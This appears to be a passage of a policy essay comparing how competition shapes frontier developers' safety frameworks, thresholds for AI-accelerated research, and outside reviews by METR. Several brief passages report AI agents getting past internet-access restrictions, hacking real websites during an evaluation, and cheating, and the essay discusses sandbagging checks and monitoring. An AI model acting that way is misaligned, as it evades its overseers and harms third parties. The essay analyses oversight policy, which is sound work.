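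The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz used this concession in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) to argue that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and draws its rivals into both. He considered even the best current safety practices badly inadequate, so he thought this was a poor trade. He also argued that a company could lead on safety while second in the race to superintelligence, and that Amodei mostly asserted, rather than argued, that careful work can make the risks very small. His objection to the trade depends on how hard alignment is, and someone who expects today's methods to be nearly good enough should find the trade much better.

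A commenter on StanislavKrym's post put the defence in numbers. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance when one of its rivals does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. This comparison assumes full displacement, meaning that Anthropic's decision to build would remove all of the rival's risk. The formula from the worked release decision gives a different result if there is no displacement. If a rival is certain to build and poses a 40 percent risk, adding Anthropic's own 20 percent risk would raise the total from 40 percent to 52. Anthropic would have to remove 37.5 percent of the rival's risk to break even. A company that other developers imitate might achieve that, but the commenter doesn't mention that the argument depends on it.

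### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's essay. They wrote that keeping people in control is both the reason to go on building AI and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They proposed that the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

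They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower score. Pachocki, who had proposed the measure the week before, admitted that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some of what models gain by reasoning step by step. These are serious faults in a measure meant to reassure rivals, because a company could stay within the limit while its model grew more capable in ways the score doesn't capture, and everyone else would have reason to suspect that this was happening.

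Altman and Brockman wanted common standards partly so that the more careful companies wouldn't be left behind. Constantin observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei had at least proposed a federal law, with outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a limit on how fast AI can improve AI.

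His proposals also offer evidence both for and against the charge of regulatory capture. He wanted states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they had followed the rules. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for a single mild federal law that overrode the states and protected it from lawsuits. But a trillion-dollar company can afford embedded evaluators and audits more easily than a start-up can, and Anthropic had already begun several of the practices it wanted the law to require. Rules can be good even if they partly serve the company proposing them, so legislators would do better to judge the proposals on their merits than by the company's motives.

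The OpenAI post goes further than Amodei's essay in one sentence, where Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. Taken literally, this rules out the competitor argument where the stakes are highest, because OpenAI would hold back even if a careless rival were about to build such a system. They said every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. Altman and Brockman did not say who would decide whether a given system would give up that control.

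Little of this was echoed in China. Berkowitz wrote in September that no one there was having the same kind of moment. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, mostly relays an American report on OpenAI's proposal. It notes that OpenAI offered fewer details than Anthropic and didn't mention government involvement, and that the two companies had paused for different reasons. OpenAI paused after a series of incidents, including one in which an agent found a hole in the company's restrictions on internet access and reached public chatbot services, and users' images leaked as a result. The article includes no response from a Chinese developer or official, so it doesn't show whether one would slow down.

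### What still depends on rivals

Two of the leaders' statements no longer depend on what a rival does. OpenAI has said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Amodei, in a parenthesis in his November essay, wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This goes further than *Core Views*, which said only that Anthropic would sound the alarm and gather the evidence if safety proved essentially unsolvable. Both commitments apply only once the company's leaders conclude that the danger is too great. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence was not enough to trigger Amodei's commitment.

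Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. His first reason was that authoritarian states must not be the first to build it. He had written in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because if they slowed any more, those projects would pull ahead.

By his own figures, this limit is tight. In September he hoped that slowing down would give alignment research "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. In November he put the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. So even if every American company slowed down together and used up the entire lead, they would usually get less time than he wanted. The rest would have to come from slowing China, by agreement or through export controls, or from Chinese developers slowing down on their own. Some of them might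 do so when the Americans did, because they learn from American models.

The argument therefore has to be settled next within the American government. OpenAI has asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies would need official support to be legal. But when reporters asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in September about a pause, he said "We can't pause" because the Chinese won't, which is how a lab leader might have answered three years earlier.

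## What safety policies say about competitors

Reasoning about careless rivals doesn't commit a company to anything when an executive offers it in an interview, but in a safety framework it can determine which safeguards a model needs before the company trains or releases it. Anthropic has rewritten its rules about rivals twice since 2023 and keeps the old versions online, so anyone can compare them.

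### How Anthropic's exception grew

In version 1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became too capable for the safeguards it had ready. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. To judge how much a model added to the risk of catastrophic misuse, it compared the model with search engines and textbooks but left out other companies' language models. Anthropic explained in a footnote that counting them could start a "race to the bottom", and that the danger of other companies' models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

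Anthropic allowed for loosening these rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless somebody stopped it. AI also had to be useful for stopping it. An American competitor with slightly weaker filters would not have qualified. Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as it could.

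Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, widened the exception so that it no longer required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed one of the policy's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic did this, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and work hard to persuade the American government to regulate.

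The exception appeared in a footnote to the rules for amending the policy. Under those rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board decides after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors. The footnote set no standard for the evidence about the rival.

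The reasoning also changed between 2023 and 2024. In 2023, AI had to help stop the reckless actor, which is a kind of displacement. In 2024, it was enough that Anthropic would add only a little to an existing risk, and Anthropic assumed that this would be the case. Suppose the rival's model carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's carries 1 percent with the required safeguards and 6 percent without them. If there is no displacement and the models fail independently, dropping the safeguards raises the total risk from 10.9 percent to 15.4 percent. The increase would be small only if the two risks largely overlapped, for instance because anyone who wanted to misuse Anthropic's model could do the same harm with the rival's.

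Anthropic kept the footnote word for word in version 2.2, which was in force until February 2026. In version 3, Anthropic no longer treats a careless rival as an exception. It separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it won't commit to following the recommendations on its own. Its reason, close to the one Kaplan gave TIME, is that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

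Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It changed its policy because of a forecast about its rivals, whereas the old footnote applied only once a rival had carelessly crossed a threshold or was about to. Settling such a rule early makes sense, because a company that waits for the emergency has to decide under more pressure. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than what a rival has already released.

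Anthropic described its previous policy as a commitment to keep its own models' risk acceptable whether or not other developers did the same. That description omits a footnote that let Anthropic depart from that commitment. The rewrite was therefore less of a break than either Anthropic or its critics suggested, although it made a little-noticed exception standard practice.

How far Anthropic's own plans fall short of its recommendations depends on how dangerous the model is. For models that could help a person with an undergraduate science degree make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to everyone.

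Anthropic recommends much stronger safeguards for models that could replace a large team of top AI researchers. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that stealing or using such a model wouldn't make even a state-backed team or a malicious insider significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The controls should restrict even the chief executive. For its own models at that level, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, monitor its AI development closely, test its models' alignment and publish what it finds. It wrote that it can't guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

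Anthropic attributed the change only partly to rivals. In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic (2026) also blamed ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that a single company may be unable to meet. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable attackers is "currently not possible". A developer that promised to pause until it had such security might never resume, even without competitors. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the future safeguards loosely, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

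### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current after updating its policy page on December 2. It contains three promises about competitors, two of which can require a delay. Those two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

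Anthropic's safety policy covers two cases in which it has, or will soon have, a model that could pose a catastrophic risk. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safety measure that is much better than its own and no harder to adopt, but it won't necessarily delay a model while it does so.

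| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Promise to delay a highly capable model |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have one | Delay until it can argue that it has contained the risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all who have one, or soon will, can contain the risk | Delay until its own safeguards match theirs |
| At least one close rival is careless | None |
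| Unclear how close or how careful they are | None |

Anthropic has not promised to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the case the competitor argument describes. It wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises don't cover, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. The six-week delay to pretraining that Amodei announced in November shows that the company will sometimes choose to wait. But rivals can't count on such a choice in advance, so it gives them less reason to slow down than a promise would.

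Uncertainty also favours going ahead. Anthropic needs clear evidence to conclude that it is in the lead, but it can end the delay as soon as it no longer believes the lead is significant. Following Musk's advice to overestimate competitors would release a company from its promise to delay. A team that wanted to continue could sincerely ask whether it *must* believe that no rival is close, and a rumour about another company's secret model might be enough for it to answer no.

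The promise to match careful rivals is fragile because one careless rival cancels it. If four close rivals each have an independent 80 percent chance of being able to show that they have contained the risk, the probability that all four can do so is only 41 percent.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. This made the conditions more pressing, because Anthropic may soon have the kind of model these promises cover. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one too. It would also struggle to find strong evidence that all its rivals can contain the risk,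 given Pachocki's September warning about alignment and monitoring across the industry. So probably neither promise to delay applies.

### The procedure for marginal risk

When neither promise applies, Anthropic can go ahead on the grounds that its marginal risk is small, but this brings extra duties. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Suppose it finds that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution. The report must then also cover:

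- what it knows about how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what good comes of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports and then inform the board and the Trust. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. The new procedure is stricter on this point than the old footnote, which gave the Trust only a right to be consulted. It also requires a comparison with rivals, which the footnote did not.

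The protection the Trust's vote offers depends on the Trust's independence and expertise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's stock-market filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He also thought the Trust looked well suited to overseeing a company but not to judging AI safety. Someone must also decide whether marginal risk played a "major" role in a decision, which determines whether the board and the Trust must vote on it. Interpreting the policy is one of the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties, so the person who decides this may be one of the two people whose decision would be put to the vote.

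A more serious problem is that the procedure begins only if Anthropic concludes that the absolute risk is high. If its staff conclude that the risk is low, they don't have to compare the company with its rivals or ask the Trust for approval. A team that wants to go ahead therefore has a reason to hope for a low risk estimate.

But the incentive to underestimate the risk was probably stronger under version 1, when a high estimate could have stopped training. Staff can now report a high risk without forcing the company to stop, which is the main advantage of an open exception.

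People outside the safety team have some chance of catching a biased estimate. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, and the Trust can request an outside review. Anthropic must also arrange one if the report covers highly capable models and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and Anthropic has promised not to restrict what they publish except to protect confidential information.

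The timing weakens these checks. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The board and the Trust could therefore vote before the reviewers finish, although Anthropic says it will try to have reviews completed first. Risk reports also don't accompany every release. Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy doesn't require that analysis to include the comparison with rivals. The public might not see the comparison until months after the decision it helped justify.

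The comparison with rivals is also open to the bias Williams and colleagues warned about. Anthropic could reduce that bias by asking the same outside testers to examine its model and a rival's, at least for models already on sale.

Anthropic's reports on its advocacy may also tell readers little unless they are detailed. Lansing (2026) points out in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed the weaker SB 53. However, after legislators amended SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A report could accurately list both bills as evidence that the company supports regulation but leave out the changes it asked for, which are what critics most want to know.

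### Clauses at other companies

The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025 allows it to lower its own requirements for a high or critical capability if another developer builds or releases a system with that capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are. An internal safety group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

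If OpenAI can't tell how careful a rival is, its ordinary requirements still apply. Anthropic, in the same situation, has no duty to delay a highly capable model, though it still keeps the safeguards it has promised regardless of what rivals do. In this respect OpenAI's clause is closer to the second version of Anthropic's policy than to the third.

Being more protective than a careless rival can be a very low standard. Suppose OpenAI's filters catch 99 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's catch half. OpenAI could lower its figure to 60 percent and still be more protective, although it would let through 40 times as many dangerous requests. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI could argue that attackers would use the rival's model anyway. The clause therefore depends heavily on how well OpenAI can predict what attackers would do.

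Google DeepMind's clause was vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on what others did. This reasoning makes most sense for protecting models from theft. If thieves can easily steal an equally capable model from a rival, guarding one company's model may achieve little. The reasoning makes less sense for preventing a model from acting against its developer's wishes, because each such model is a separate danger.

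Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reached the critical risk level, at which Meta would stop development, only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta couldn't reduce the risk enough. On a natural reading, a model doesn't uniquely enable a catastrophe that a rival's model already makes possible. A rival's release could therefore lower the risk rating of Meta's model without Meta having to announce an exception.

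When Anthropic assesses whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, it compares the model with a world that has only the AI of 2023. A rival's new release therefore doesn't make Anthropic's model look any less dangerous. Rivals can still affect what Anthropic does about the danger.

xAI's August 2025 framework used a fixed limit for misuse. The company would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 of the restricted requests in its tests. That limit stays the same whatever rivals do, but a fixed limit can still be lenient. If a model answers one in 20 requests at random, someone who makes 14 separate attempts has about an even chance of getting an answer.

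| Policy | When rivals matter | Who decides | Evidence about rivals | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | A reckless bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | The board, after consulting the Trust and governments | No standard set | Its case for loosening the rules, as far as possible |
| Anthropic, version 2 (2024) | A rival passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | The board, after consulting the Trust | No standard set | The overall risk from AI, including its own |
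| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk while the industry's absolute risk is high | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | A comparison of models and safeguards | A risk report that includes the comparison, with some redactions |
| OpenAI (2025) | A rival has a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, with oversight from a board committee | Rigorous confirmation | The change, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger |
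| Google DeepMind (2025) | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Google's own governance bodies | No standard in the clause | Nothing specific in the clause |
| Meta (2025) | Another system already makes the same catastrophe possible | Meta's leadership | Whatever shows that the model isn't unique | Nothing specific in the definition |

### An honest exception or a weaker promise

The best defence of version 3 is that a company shouldn't make promises it expects to break. Anthropic's board could always have amended the earlier policy, and if it had done so just before a dangerous release, governments and rivals who had relied on the promise would have been unprepared. With an open exception, they know in advance that they can't count on one company to stop alone, and that they need a law or an agreement if they want it to stop.

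Conditional promises can also encourage restraint. In a stag hunt, a developer that promises to be careful when its rivals are careful gives them a reason to be careful and to prove it. But two developers can make the same promise and each wait for the other to go first, so that neither slows down even though both have kept their word. The outside evaluators Amodei proposes could help by supplying the strong evidence about rivals that Anthropic's promise requires.

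Critics can reply that a promise that depends on rivals binds a company least when a careless rival is close behind, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic's promises to delay don't cover that case. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told TIME in February 2026 that the change was understandable but a bad sign. He worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

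Anthropic's account of its earlier policy partly supports the critics. When it announced version 3, Anthropic said the old requirements had made it develop better classifiers to block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. At the higher levels, it has now replaced such requirements with public goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. Anthropic says it could manage the earlier safeguards, but one company may be unable to put the later ones in place. That is a fair reason not to promise them, but it doesn't show that the company will work as hard towards softer goals as it did to meet requirements.

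The financial pressure has also grown. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, and that it told investors it will lose to rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research. The promises to delay apply to the same models that would speed up that research. In 2023 Anthropic promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause, but version 3.4 contains no such promise. Anthropic should still be able to afford a short one, since by Mowshowitz's count it has $131 billion on hand, and it could keep selling its existing models while it paused training.

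Anthropic could also have promised to pause for a fixed period, such as two months, whenever a highly capable model lacked the safeguards it recommends to the industry. This would have been a middle option between pausing indefinitely and promising nothing when a careless rival is close. It wouldn't have required impossible security or giving up Anthropic's place at the frontier, and outsiders could have checked whether the company kept its word. In November, Anthropic chose to give up six weeks, which suggests that it could have managed such a pause.

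## Whether the evidence required to call a model safe has fallen

If competition biases safety judgments, developers should have accepted weaker evidence that their models were safe as the race sped up. Several episodes since 2024 look like this, but a company can end up relying on weaker evidence for different reasons:

- It loosened its standard and now accepts evidence it would once have rejected.
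- Its tests stopped being informative, for example because every recent model gets nearly full marks.
- It defined its threshold badly, so a harmless model could cross it or a dangerous one could stay below it.

Only a loosened standard directly supports the charge of rationalization, but the other problems can lead a company to loosen its standard. When a test stops working, the company can admit that it no longer knows how dangerous its model is, or it can still conclude that the model is safe from whatever evidence is left. In the second case it has lowered its standard of proof, even if its written rules haven't changed.

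### A threshold that kept changing

The best-documented case is Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic added it to its safety policy in October 2024, because models that speed up AI development could make progress too fast for the company to evaluate the risks. Under the current version of the policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
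- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling that rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold improvement. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

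Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers would need even more help than that, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes about nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, puts the figure at perhaps ten, because good ideas get harder to find. So although METR calls this an early warning threshold, Anthropic might not cross it until AI made its researchers about ten times as productive.

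Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold twice in 2026. It described the April changes as mostly clarifications, with some changes of substance to "better reflect our underlying intent". In July it considered a case in which progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, but AI tools bring it back to the old pace. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been without AI, but progress isn't speeding up. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, since it gives no reason to expect a runaway acceleration. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

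These reasons support the view that Anthropic had defined the threshold badly. The timing invites suspicion, because the July revision took effect on July 8 and the company's next risk report assessed its models as of July 15. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects to changing rules when a company may be about to break them. He thinks companies should honour a threshold even when they believe crossing it in a particular case shouldn't count, because people rushing to release a model tend to rationalize.

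But the July decision about constant or slowing progress can't explain why Anthropic judged itself below the threshold that month, because its progress was speeding up. The definition also counts a doubling that Anthropic merely expects, so it would be a poor way to avoid ever meeting the threshold. The company later relied on that wording to declare the threshold met.

### The February report

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded in a risk report that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed this part of the report and agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it.

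METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic's judgment of these risks rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff because its tests had become too easy for its models. In its original review, METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if the 16 had been a random sample and had all answered no, about a sixth of their colleagues could plausibly have disagreed.

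METR also pointed out that AI might greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it, which Anthropic's argument did not cover. By the autumn, this possibility was the main concern.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of what it learned after Opus 4.6 was released, including the results of its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. This evidence didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so it couldn't have justified that decision.

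In February, then, the tests had stopped being informative, and Anthropic drew a stronger conclusion than its remaining evidence allowed. This would be a clearer case of a falling standard if Anthropic had earlier rejected a similar survey as too weak, but METR's review doesn't show that it had. The review did have some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

### The August report

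Anthropic's second risk report, published in August, raised the company's rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's argument supported "very low", but that the company chose the higher rating because it was less certain than before. The increase doesn't fit the simplest version of the rationalization reading, in which risk estimates fall as competition grows.

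It rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction than in February because models had reached the top of its best tests. ai.rud.is describes this rating as unchanged, whereas METR gives the February conclusion as "very low", so the rating either stayed the same or rose.

Anthropic also disclosed mistakes that cast doubt on its earlier assurances. For eleven months it failed to notice a gap in the classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz mentions another lapse, in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The late discovery weakens its argument that monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. But a company determined to reassure people would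 have had good reason to keep quiet about both lapses, and Mowshowitz, who disputes much of the report's reasoning, was grateful for the disclosures.

Anthropic was less forthcoming about the pace of research. According to Zinner, it wrote in the public report that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which saw the private version, calculated that the figures there implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but few readers would guess from it that the company was so close to its threshold.

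METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. The dispute was therefore over whether the models had crossed the threshold, since METR accepted that the risk was low.

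Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered misalignment in a separate review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes. METR published its two reviews about ten and twelve weeks after the risk report, which would have been too late to affect any decision made that summer.

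### The November estimate

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no money for the work but got free use of Anthropic's models.

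The main measurement is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's score had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taken at face value, this interval leaves roughly a 40 percent chance that the true figure was above 2, so this measurement alone couldn't show whether Anthropic had met its threshold.

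The answer also depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A team that wanted to stay below the threshold could have chosen a method that gave 1.3 and sincerely reported a comfortable margin.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. He cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may be a poor guide to messier work.

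Anthropic's published estimates had been lower. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had estimated the speedup at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier in one model's system card, the safety document published with a release, and at about 1.7 in another. But outsiders with less reason to want a low number had also underestimated it. METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. This makes it more likely that Anthropic's low estimates were honest mistakes, although METR had seen less of the data before its visit.

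METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a good reason if the details would help a careless rival catch up, but it means that competition can weaken the evidence available to outsiders even if it doesn't affect the company's internal standard.

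### What Anthropic did when it met the threshold

Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed within eight days. On November 2 it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 9 it published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it didn't believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day it stated in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress.

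The statements of November 9 and 10 are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company is heading. Anthropic also declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, when it could have waited for clearer data, which is the opposite of what the rationalization reading predicts. But METR had published its findings five days earlier, so silence would have been awkward. And Anthropic made the declaration in a securities filing, where playing down a known risk can bring lawsuits. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

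The declaration may not oblige Anthropic to do much immediately. Its policy requires outside review of heavily redacted reports only if a particular model has crossed the threshold. On November 10 Anthropic reached its conclusion about its overall progress, without naming a model, so it can meet its threshold without having a model that triggers the review. Its next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, should show how it interprets this rule. Mowshowitz noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust hadn't used its power to request a review of the August report.

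Anthropic had already done some of what it planned for this threshold. One plan was to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this goal as completed on October 6, almost three months early. The policy's goal is for internal testers to do better than the outsiders, but the completed goal was only for them to match or exceed the outsiders, and only on safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The difference is small, but it shows how a company can meet a narrower version of its own goal without rewriting the original.

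Another plan was to log and analyse all critical AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the outside evaluators the company has promised to admit will see data comparable to what its own risk assessors have. The evaluators could then examine the forecasts behind a statement like that of November 10. Zinner points out that outsiders can't do this now.

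Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that, three weeks after that statement, Anthropic paused the general release of more advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. It also put off pretraining its next generation. One would hope for both steps from a company that expected its next models to cross the threshold. But the policy didn't clearly require either, so neither shows that the threshold itself did much to constrain the company.

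Anthropic has also not needed to justify going ahead by comparing itself with rivals. The August report discussed both marginal and absolute risk, but the special procedure for marginal risk does not apply when absolute risk is rated low. The absolute risk rating is therefore still the critical judgment, and the tests behind it had stopped being informative.

The problem extends beyond Anthropic's own tests. When METR tried to measure the length of tasks that Claude Mythos Preview could complete, only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR therefore gave no precise estimate. It has since built harder tasks, but its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still found that such abilities were becoming harder to measure.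 Competition may contribute indirectly, because faster releases leave testers less time to replace tests that have become too easy.

### Less time and less paper at other companies

The clearest accusation that a developer has lowered its standard is against OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the company's testing, that staff and outside testers were getting days instead of months to examine new models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3, a more capable model. The newspaper attributed the change to pressure to release models quickly and keep a competitive edge.

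OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is possible, since a computer can run in an afternoon tests that once took a team a month. But automation can't always find dangers that nobody has thought of. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Testers who had a week with o3 would probably have missed any danger that took that long to find.

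By that summer, at least one kind of testing at OpenAI had improved. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls its evaluation of GPT-5 before release a big step forward in assessing whether a model could cause a catastrophic loss of control. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the test results might be misleading. METR also used an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning to help judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and the review found many cases of the model cheating. METR was praising its own work, but it did have new kinds of evidence. This suggests that the time allowed for testing is a poor measure of how much a company learns, and that OpenAI's standard may have fallen in some areas and risen in others.

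Google and xAI released models before they published the evidence that the models were safe. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published a short model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. It said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. Google had promised the American government in 2023 to report on significant new models, so whether it kept that promise depended on whether an "experimental" model that anyone can use counts as released. A Google product head told TechCrunch that the company was launching models faster to keep up with the industry. That explains the hurry, but doesn't show that Google accepted weaker evidence internally.

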